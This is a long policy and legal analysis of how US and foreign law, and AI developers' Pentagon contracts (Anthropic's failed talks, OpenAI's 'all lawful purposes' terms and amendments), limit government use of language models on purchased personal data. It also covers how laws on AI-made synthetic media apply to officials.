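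Commercially available information starts with ordinary apps and websites, which collect people's locations, browsing and purchases. Data brokers combine and resell this data. Location records usually carry an advertising identifier instead of a name. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, when digital data brokers barely existed. The law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. But the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) points out that the companies can sell it to a broker, which can then sell it to an agency.

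The Brennan Center, which campaigns against government purchases of personal data, has compiled a long list of reported purchases. ICE recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. The Defense Department bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide. The NSA, part of the same department, buys records of Americans' internet activity, including who communicated with whom inside the country. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following its privacy policies. A working group set up by the director of national intelligence concluded that nobody in the intelligence agencies knew exactly what they had bought.

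Agencies say they need no warrant because *Carpenter* concerned a company that the government had forced to hand over its records, whereas brokers sell theirs willingly. ICE has also argued that an advertising identifier, unlike a phone number, raises no Fourth Amendment concern. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious because buyers can work out whose phone it is, often just from where it usually is at three in the morning.

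*Chatrie* weakened the agencies' case. The Court held that doing ordinary things on a phone does not count as sharing data in a way that frees a company to pass it on to the government. It is hard to see why a payment should change that. But Google had handed over its data under a warrant, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) notes that neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided whether a purchase is a search. A ruling on that question could take years. Few people ever learn that an agency bought their data, and the Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the warrant was issued.

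The next step is to join the records. Suppose one file shows a phone that is at a certain house at night and at a mosque on Friday afternoons. A property register gives the owner's name, a marketing file gives her email address, and an old forum account under that address contains a bitter post about an immigration raid. An investigator could assemble this for one woman in an afternoon. Conventional software could already match phones to houses for a whole city, so that part doesn't require a language model.

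The model mostly does the reading. It can tell that the post criticises the government even if it mentions neither the president nor ICE, judge whether two differently spelled names belong to the same person, and write up the result. *All Lawful Use* argues that the size and cost of this work used to be the strongest restraint on government, and gives the loyalty score as its example of what AI now makes possible. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans. The Brennan Center cites a report that the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI on Americans' browsing and location records.

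Joining records also leads to more mistakes. If the house has a lodger, the phone may belong to him and the forum post to another resident, but a fluent summary would attribute both to one person. The agency may never discover the mistake, because it has no reason to ask either of them.

Several bills would ban these purchases unless the agency had a warrant or another legal order. The best known is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. Members have since put versions of it into larger surveillance bills. A House version appears in BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026). Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) covers purchases by federal law enforcement. The Senate bill would also renew Section 702 for four years and require a warrant to read Americans'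 messages, except in emergencies, according to the Office of Rep. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill*. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 March, according to wtfvote.us' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026).

The gap was still open in November 2026, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to close it. The fight over Section 702 gives reformers some leverage because the government badly wants the section back. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

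Opponents of a ban argue that it would endanger public safety, and that it makes little sense to deny the government data that any company, or China, can buy. The Brennan Center replies that companies cannot arrest, deport or tax people, that the Justice Department already restricts sales of sensitive data to China, and that police needed legal orders for this information until recently. The reply about companies seems the strongest, because an immigration agency with the power to deport someone can do her far more harm with this data than a shop that guesses her politics and sends her annoying advertisements.

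State law may restrict the brokers in the meantime. Privacy advocates have asked Maryland to investigate brokers for selling data to police and immigration agencies (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). They allege the sales break the state's privacy law, one of the strictest in the country. A developer whose customer relies on bought data could reasonably ask whether the seller was legally allowed to sell it.

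### Rules the executive can change alone

Only Congress can change FISA, the Privacy Act or the Posse Comitatus Act. The president can rewrite an executive order at any time, and Justice Department lawyers have said he may depart from one without publishing a change. Departments can rewrite their own directives, though the attorney general must approve some of them. The extra checks on "high-impact" AI come from a White House memorandum, which exempts national security systems.

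| Rule | Who can change it | Effect on a loyalty score built from bought data |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Courts, through interpretation | Unsettled |
| FISA | Congress | Probably none, since nobody intercepts anything |
| Privacy Act | Congress | Probably bars it, unless the law enforcement exception applies |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | Limits the military's role in arrests, probably not in analysis |
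| Executive Order 12333 | President | Allows buying the data under approved procedures |
| Pentagon directives and manuals | Pentagon, sometimes with the attorney general | Add conditions that the department can revise |
| White House memorandum on AI | White House | Requires extra checks outside national security systems |

The executive also interprets the statutes before any court does, and often no court ever rules on them. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers concluded that he had inherent power to collect Americans' phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. The programme later came under court supervision, and Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015. A supplier that had agreed in 2002 to supply the government for "all lawful purposes" would have been told the programme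 was lawful, but could not have seen the secret opinion behind that claim.

### Laws written for governments' use of AI

None of the American statutes above mentions AI. The European Union's AI Act does restrict it directly, and its Article 5 bans certain uses outright, including several that a government might want:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
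- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage
- using biometric data to infer people's race, religion or political opinions, with an exception for some police work
- identifying faces live in public places for law enforcement, apart from listed exceptions

Police may use live identification to look for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A national law must permit it, and a court or an independent authority must approve it, though in an emergency the approval can come shortly afterwards. In the missing child case, European law could allow a search that Anthropic's public policy would block.

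A loyalty score that made people lose their jobs or benefits would almost certainly break Article 5 of the EU AI Act if a welfare ministry ran it. But under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, including private contractors working for an intelligence service.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a domestic intelligence service and the police share a model, the Act still covers the police's use, because it treats ordinary law enforcement as separate from national security. The line between the two is unclear in practice, so a government could move the monitoring of protesters from the police to its intelligence service and claim that the Act no longer applied. The protesters could still invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, but they would first have to find out about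 the programme.

A narrower Texas law took effect in January 2026. It bars state and local bodies from using AI to give people a social score that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment, or that infringes their legal rights. It also bars them from using AI to identify people without their consent from biometric data or images gathered online, where gathering the material would infringe those rights. The scoring ban depends on the body's intent, which is hard to prove, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The law does not bind federal agencies, so ICE could run a system in Houston that the city's police could not.

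The United Kingdom, by contrast, openly authorises bulk data collection. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets its intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk and hold large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A minister issues the warrants, and a judicial commissioner must normally approve them. In 2024 Parliament added a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Data protection law also gives the agencies wide exemptions where national security requires them.

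Privacy International concludes that the agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That may understate the importance of warrant approval, which is a stronger check than an American agency faces when it buys data from a broker. But an approved warrant makes bulk analysis lawful, so a promise to obey British law would not rule it out. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their agencies already used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation", and general-purpose models are good at both.

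Russian law goes much further. Since 2018 telecoms operators have had to store the content of everybody's calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years. Operators must also give the Federal Security Service direct access to their networks. Officers formally need a court order to intercept messages, but they don't have to show it to the operator. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found this kind of interception system particularly prone to abuse.

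A Russian security service could accurately tell a developer that Russian law lets it hold these messages and requires companies to help. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in Russia. But a developer that accepts every lawful use elsewhere needs a reason to refuse there, and Russian law does not provide one. The developer will have to appeal to human rights or the quality of the courts, and American and British agencies can then fairly expect it to apply the same standards to them.

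### Whether existing law is enough

OpenAI has argued that American law already protects citizens from much government surveillance. When it announced its deal with the Pentagon, it cited laws that "heavily restrict" the department from domestic surveillance, and its contract refers to several of them. It also pointed to its own safeguards. A defender of this argument could add that unlawful wiretapping is a crime, and that Congress and inspectors general can see secret programmes that a company cannot.

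Some evidence also suggests that legal controls change behaviour. The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' data under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law in 2024. The figures don't show how many of the remaining searches were justified.

*All Lawful Use* replies that a contract which permits whatever the law permits adds nothing to the law. It grants that the law significantly restricts domestic surveillance, but regards mass analysis of bought data as legal, except for some phone location records because of *Carpenter*. That exception is less solid than the paper suggests, since agencies have kept buying such records. But "legal" is too strong a word after *Chatrie*, and the Privacy Act may well forbid a score based on political speech.

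The uncertainty itself is the problem for a developer, because the agency's lawyers will be the first to decide whether a purchase or a score is lawful, probably in secret. The work will then go ahead unless somebody with a right to sue finds out. Existing law seems reliable enough for wiretaps and for records the government demands from a company, because a court is usually involved, but it is a poor basis for deciding what a model may do with data an agency already has.

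Lawmakers who want to restrict military AI can face the same problem. An amendment to the annual defence bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would bar Pentagon spending on AI used for domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant". The government maintains that it needs no warrant to buy data, so the Pentagon could argue that the amendment doesn't cover the loyalty score. A rule based on individual suspicion would cover the score however the courts rule on the purchase.

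## Writing the contract

A developer that wants a limit stricter than the law, such as a rule based on individual suspicion, has to get the customer to accept it in a contract. The developer can name the uses it prohibits and permit everything else, or it can sign an "all lawful purposes" clause, which permits whatever the law does not forbid. Although the choice hardly matters for translating manuals or planning supply routes, it matters a great deal for uses that are harmful but legal, or whose legality no court has settled, such as analyzing data the government has bought.

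The wording may also affect what a developer can train its model to refuse. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), Anthropic and the Pentagon both believed that a developer bound by an "all lawful" clause could not legally design its safety stack to block lawful requests. Mowshowitz, a blogger who openly sided with Anthropic and relied partly on private sources, doesn't vouch for this legal theory. If the theory is right, the clause takes away much of the developer's technical as well as contractual control.

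The same clause also permits different things in different countries. The AI Act would still limit social scoring by a European police force, while a British intelligence agency with an approved warrant could analyse bulk datasets.

### Why the Pentagon wanted every lawful use

The Pentagon's practical argument was that soldiers cannot stop to check a supplier's list of exceptions. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official said in Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said that a right to all lawful uses would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", Common Dreams reported. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary of the department's AI strategy by the reseller Carahsoft, says the clause's purpose is "enabling full military application".

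Officials also objected on principle to a company setting limits. Parnell said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He also said the department would never promise a company in writing not to defend the country.

The practical argument is a good one for a rescue mission, where people could die if a model refuses halfway through. It is much weaker for sorting Americans' location records, which is seldom so urgent and which the parties can discuss in advance. Mowshowitz also says that defence contracts routinely restrict how the military uses a product, and that the "all lawful" language is unusual.

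### What Anthropic asked for and what the Pentagon offered

Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions already in its contract terms, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither exception had slowed the military's adoption of Claude. His public statement did not define mass domestic surveillance but gave the example of AI assembling purchased records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

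The Pentagon offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic told CBS News that the offer came "paired with legalese" that would let the department ignore the limits. Even without the legalese, the offer would have done little to limit the department's purchases of data, because the department considers them lawful.

Mowshowitz quotes one example of the disputed language, a clause he attributes to Michael, in which the department promised to monitor the AI system and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole. If the department decided that an override was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might seize control of the override, the promise would not bind it. The worry about enemies is sensible, but the contract could have named it as the only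 exception.

By the end of the talks, according to Mowshowitz, the department was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate". Anthropic had also become willing to let the Pentagon use Claude on material collected under FISA, provided that Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The department insisted on that analysis, and the talks failed. Amodei described the Pentagon's offers less favourably, saying in a CBS interview transcribed by The Singju Post that it had not agreed to Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way".

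Michael described the same obstacle from the department's side. According to SecurityWeek, he said Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system". Anthropic disputes parts of his account, but this part fits Mowshowitz's. Michael's remark is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, unless officials don't count analyzing public or bought data as surveillance.

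### OpenAI's original terms

OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed the contract that Friday, 27 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February.

The two published paragraphs begin by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". They don't identify these protocols. OpenAI is allowed to block a lawful request if the protocols include its own safeguards, but perhaps not if they are the department's procedures. OpenAI says it has full control over its safety stack, but neither paragraph mentions the stack.

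A contract document released under the Freedom of Information Act suggests that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse requests. It described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon now says no active contract contains the phrase. The signed February update has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The document is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

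One of OpenAI's announced red lines rules out "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit. But the contract forbids the system to take over such decisions only where law, regulation or department policy already requires a human to approve them. The clause therefore wouldn't stop the system from assigning loyalty scores on its own if no existing rule required an official to approve them.

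For intelligence work, the contract requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other listed authorities. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) points out that these authorities have rarely prevented large surveillance programmes. Agencies relied on the executive order to run several programmes that collected data on millions of people, and on a provision of FISA to collect phone records in bulk for a decade.

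The contract then forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. The word could exclude almost nothing, as in OpenAI's later principles. OpenAI replied that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use does not cover it. But the published clauses do not contain the words "mass domestic surveillance".

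The reply also assumes that the two sides agree about the law. When a user of X asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* contrasted her answer with a declassified intelligence report describing purchases of such data and a Pentagon letter stating that the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved them. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, suggested that OpenAI might understand its own contract differently from the Pentagon. If so, each side could have signed in good faith and still expect the other to give way.

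The last sentence bars use for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit. Like the earlier restrictions, it repeats a duty the department already had. Repeating a duty in the contract has some value, because unlawful use then becomes a breach the supplier can complain about. Without such a clause, a supplier usually has no right to sue merely because an agency spied on somebody else. But none of these clauses clearly prohibits a use that the law allows.

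### The amendment of 2 March

After protests from users and employees, Altman conceded that the first agreement had been "opportunistic and sloppy", EFF reports. OpenAI then published two sentences to add to the agreement. As of 3 March, the parties had reportedly not signed these additions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). In September, OpenAI said that its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but it did not release the full text.

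The first new sentence bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA.

Critics read that opening as a limit on the ban. AI researcher Jeremy Howard shared an informal opinion from a law firm's chief executive that the ban applies only as far as existing law does. EFF adds that the government has long considered mass surveillance consistent with applicable law. On this reading, the sentence forbids only illegal surveillance, which the original contract already did.

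OpenAI replies that the new language "makes explicit" a ban that includes surveillance through purchased data. The contract's next sentence supports this reading because it specifically mentions commercially acquired information. The department believed it could lawfully buy such information, so those words would have almost no effect if the ban covered only unlawful conduct. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect.

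The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem. A former Pentagon AI official told The Intercept that it was a "get out of jail free card". When intelligence agencies pick up Americans' data while pursuing foreigners, they call it "incidental", even if they knew in advance that they would collect it. Laperruque applies this to the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. If only 1% of the app's 98 million users were American, the military acquired records on about 980,000 Americans, arguably without intending to surveil any of them.

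OpenAI's published explanation does not address incidental collection. The fullest reply came from Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He thinks critics have focused too much on "legalese". To him, the contract matters as a shared understanding that the models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including through commercial data. The real test, he says, will be the safeguards. He argues that a safety stack can prevent mass surveillance without catching every request, because such surveillance takes many requests.

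Barak is right that a classifier may detect ten thousand searches more easily than a lawyer can prove one official's intention. But somebody must first tell the classifier's designers what to look for. If OpenAI and the department disagree about incidental data, they will also disagree about which searches the safeguards should block.

In the second new sentence, the department "understands" the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons, including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get around this. The lawyer could argue that surveillance means interception, as in FISA, and that tracking and monitoring imply watching somebody over time, so a single database search is none of the three. Carson also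 noted that "the Department understands" is weaker than a direct prohibition. He co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Mowshowitz quotes him as calling the amendment an improvement if the department acts in good faith.

Carson's argument about FISA looks weaker than he makes it sound. That law defines "electronic surveillance", a narrower term than the contract's "domestic surveillance". The contract's reference to purchased data would also make little sense if surveillance meant only interception, since buying a file from a broker involves none. His argument about single searches is better, because the published text doesn't define tracking or monitoring. Laperruque adds that the government has argued for years that searching data it already holds is not surveillance, even when an official looks for a particular American.

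OpenAI has not published definitions that would settle these questions. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Charlie Bullock, another lawyer whom Mowshowitz quotes, still thought the amendment was a significant improvement. He was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept it just after punishing Anthropic for asking for something so similar.

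In FISA and Executive Order 12333, "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents but generally not foreign students or temporary workers. OpenAI's later principles for national security partnerships protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so a foreign student in Ohio may have more protection under the company's policy than under the quoted contract.

OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This would be a substantial restriction, given how much data those agencies buy. But OpenAI said only that the department had "affirmed" this, and quoted no clause. Carson told The Intercept that he doubted the contract contained one. Laperruque asks whether another part of the Pentagon could run a task for the NSA, or whether intelligence staff in a joint task force could use the system.

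### Whether the contract freezes the law

Many of the terms refer to existing law, so a later change in the law could weaken them. OpenAI says this cannot happen, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If Congress or the Pentagon loosened a rule, the department would still have to meet the old standard when using OpenAI's models.

The published text does not support OpenAI's claim that the contract freezes surveillance law. Only one rule carries a version date, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and FISA of 1978 are part of their names. If "1978" meant FISA as first enacted, the contract would exclude Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, and neither side can have meant that. The contract also refers to "applicable" law and directives, which most naturally means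 those in force when somebody uses the system. Mowshowitz found that almost all the lawyers who had commented thought OpenAI was wrong, although he saw a case for its reading of the dated directive.

That directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it annually, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The contract cites the directive by date, which might keep the 2023 testing requirements in force after an update. The separate ban on autonomous weapons is less protected, because it applies where "Department policy requires human control" and gives no date for that policy.

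Freezing the law completely would not be desirable anyway. In June 2026 the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision strengthened the constitutional protection of location data, and a contract tied to the law as it stood in February would not include that protection. A developer needs a contract that requires the customer to follow the listed rules as they stood at signing and any stricter rules that come later. A single sentence could do this. OpenAI's contract may contain one in the parts that remain secret, but the company would have had good reason to quote it when it made the claim.

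### A search for a mosque's visitors

Carson's example of a request that might slip through was a search for people who had gone to a mosque in Tulsa. Suppose an analyst at a military command has bought a file of phone locations for the city. She has no court order and no suspect. She asks the model to list everyone who visited a particular mosque last Friday and match the phones to names.

The original text probably allows this. The Pentagon's rules treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available, so its lawyers could deny that the file contains "private information". A search of one building on one day is hardly "unconstrained". If this were intelligence work, the analyst would need a foreign intelligence purpose, but she could say she was looking for a foreign suspect's contacts. The more serious obstacles are outside the contract. A court might treat the purchase as a search under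 the Fourth Amendment, and the Privacy Act restricts the records federal agencies can keep of how citizens practise their religion. To object, OpenAI would have to rely on one of these laws.

Under the amended text, OpenAI would have the better case. The data is commercially acquired, the analyst asked for it on purpose, and most people would call listing a mosque's attendees surveillance. The department could answer that one search is not monitoring. It could also claim that the target is a foreigner and that the Americans on the list are incidental. That claim is harder to rebut because outsiders can't see why the analyst ran the search. So the amendment forbids the search if she only wants to know who worships there, but the department could still defend it if she names a foreign target.

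A plain prohibition could read as follows:

> The customer shall not use the model to search, combine or analyse bulk data in order to identify or profile people in the United States whom it has no specific, recorded reason to suspect, unless a court has authorised that search. This applies even to a single search, and to data the customer has bought or already holds.

This forbids the mosque search without debate about the purchase, the meaning of "monitoring" or the analyst's ultimate purpose. Attending a mosque is not a reason to suspect someone, even when a foreign suspect is in the building.

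The prohibition could delay urgent searches. Suppose a credible informant reports that an unidentified man at the mosque that Friday was planning a bombing. The government would need a court order, ideally one limited to the building and the hour, and might not have time to get it. The contract could allow an emergency search if a court reviewed it within a day or two and the agency deleted everything about people it had cleared. The exception would have to require a specific threat, so that agencies couldn't use it for routine searches.

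### Terms for other developers and agencies

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Michael said Google and xAI had also accepted the department's terms, according to SecurityWeek. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports. Anthropic was not among them, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

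That phrase comes from the Pentagon's announcement, and the individual contracts may contain restrictions the announcement left out. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, many heavily redacted. OpenAI's February update has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so the absence may mean little.

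The documents do show that suppliers have influence outside the usage terms. In the original 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI committed to advising the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecasting the risks of future models. A company could use that advisory role to warn about surveillance, but the role doesn't include a right to stop it.

Civilian agencies nearly got a broader clause than the Pentagon's. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause. It would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's usage policy.

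Resellers would have carried some of the burden. In Baker Botts' example, a company with 200 employees sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access on standard terms it could not negotiate.

After companies asked for more time to comment, GSA held the clause back from its spring update of purchasing terms, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence and added a requirement for written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract for cause. The revised clause applies only where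 a language model processes government data, according to PilieroMazza (2026). It was still a proposal in June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

The retreat suggests that ordinary commercial objections can change the government's position when the dispute hasn't been made into a test of military authority. National security agencies, however, face pressure not to give in. NSPM-11 also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

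### What a careful drafter would settle

The drafter should start with the definitions and avoid basing them on "surveillance", which intelligence lawyers and ordinary readers understand differently. It is safer to describe what the customer may not do, such as producing a list of named people from bulk data. The contract should state whether it covers purchased data, a single search, and records that carry only an advertising identifier. It should also say whether it protects everyone in the country or only citizens and permanent residents.

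The parties then need to agree on who interprets those words. Altman told OpenAI's staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to The Intercept. Altman has also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional uses, and Mowshowitz could not see how to reconcile the two positions. A contract could let the department decide what its own staff do and let the developer decide whether to provide its service for that work. Disputes could go first to security-cleared senior staff from both sides, and then to an independent arbiter. If the department relies on a secret legal opinion, the developer's cleared lawyers should be able to read it.

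To deal with changes in law, the contract should attach dated copies of the rules it relies on and treat them as a minimum. If a statute expires, as Section 702 did, the parties should know whether its restrictions still apply to their agreement.

The same restrictions should apply to subcontractors, resellers and the agency that eventually uses the model. A promise from Palantir to Anthropic is of limited use if the agency hasn't made the same promise. The agency should accept the restrictions in writing and agree that the developer can enforce them directly. The contract should also bar one office from running a prohibited search for another, which would answer Laperruque's question about the NSA.

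A developer should negotiate its audit rights before deployment, when it still has some leverage. The contract can specify which logs the customer keeps, which cleared auditors may read them, and how soon the customer must report a violation. It should also prevent officials from using those logs as another database to search.

OpenAI says it has the right to terminate its agreement, but a company might well hesitate to withdraw a system that soldiers depend on for everyone because one office had misused it. Standard US procurement terms also generally require a contractor to keep working during a dispute, although prototype agreements like these may be more flexible. A right to suspend one account or one kind of use would be more credible. The contract should give the agency short notice and a chance to correct the problem, but allow immediate suspension for serious violations. Anthropic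 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they parted, and writing such a promise into the contract would make it harder to call a suspension a threat to operations.

The parties should publish the restrictions, the definitions and any waivers in full. Operational details can stay secret, and the relevant committees of Congress can see a classified annex. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI could do nothing to clarify its agreement "except release the contract". Bullock was more sympathetic, since defence suppliers often can't publish whole contracts, but he pointed out that readers of an excerpt must decide whether to trust the company that chose it. Publishing a restriction on monitoring citizens needn't reveal operational details, and an agency that intends to obey the restriction loses little by making it public.

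## Finding the exemptions for officials in synthetic media laws

Contract terms about surveillance don't stop an agency from using a model to fabricate pictures. Legislatures have passed dozens of laws on synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, but these laws often don't bind officials. Legislators mostly had abusers, fraudsters and political campaigns in mind.

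Suppose a police force publishes an AI-made video that shows marchers throwing stones at a march that was peaceful. The force could escape a synthetic media law in four ways. The law may expressly exempt officials. It may apply only to a "person", in a sense that excludes the state. It may cover only certain images or certain months. And if the force is federal, the Constitution may prevent a state from applying its law to the force. Checking what the law covers first is quickest, because many cover only nudity and elections.

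### Which images and which months

Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* lists 46 American states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and 28 with laws on deepfakes in political communications as of January 2026. Maryland has since become the thirtieth state with an election deepfake law, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. The stone-throwing video shows no nudity and no candidate, so neither kind of law would normally apply to it.

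Carson Now reported that Nevada's AB 73 requires a disclosure on AI-made election material from a candidate or campaign. A governor running for re-election is a candidate but the state health department isn't, so the same misleading clip would need a disclosure if the governor's campaign released it, but probably not if the department did.

California's AB 2839 covered more speakers ("a person, committee, or other entity") but only election communications. It applied from 120 days before an election until, in some cases, 60 days after it. A federal judge blocked its enforcement in October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, and struck the law down the following year.

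New York's S.8420-A applies all year, but only to advertisements. It requires "all persons producing or creating" them to disclose AI-generated performers, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* explains. The law concerns avatars that don't impersonate anyone real, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Law to Make Advertisers Disclose AI Actors* (2025), so it doesn't cover a fake picture of an actual protester. Some state agencies have used AI in their advertisements, and New York Focus, in a report relayed by TechYes, noted that some of these may be exempt as public service announcements.

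Some newer laws and bills are broader. Washington's SB 5886, on "forged digital likenesses", took effect on 11 June 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Washington Senate Bill 5886*. In Congress, the NO FAKES Act would ban the unauthorised distribution of AI replicas of real people, whether intimate or not. Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June. Such a law might still not cover the police video if the stone-throwers were invented rather than copied from real people.

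The EU's AI Act would cover the video. Its definition of a deepfake includes events as well as people, and under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the event only has to be one that could plausibly have happened.

### Whether a "person" includes the government

American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a state is not a "person" under the main federal civil rights statute, and in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) it applied the presumption to a federal agency. The default definition of "person" for federal statutes, in the Dictionary Act, lists individuals, companies and associations but not governments.

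The presumption protects agencies better than it protects their employees. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that the Communications Act of 1934, under which "no person" could intercept and divulge messages, applied to federal agents who had tapped telephones. The Court accepted that general words sometimes exclude officials, such as a police officer speeding to chase a criminal, but saw nothing absurd in expecting agents to obey a wiretapping law.

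That case matters here because the TAKE IT DOWN Act added Congress's main deepfake crime to the same 1934 statute. Congress also wrote an exception for police and intelligence work, which it would hardly have needed if "any person" already excluded officers. The crime therefore probably applies to an individual officer who goes beyond the exception.

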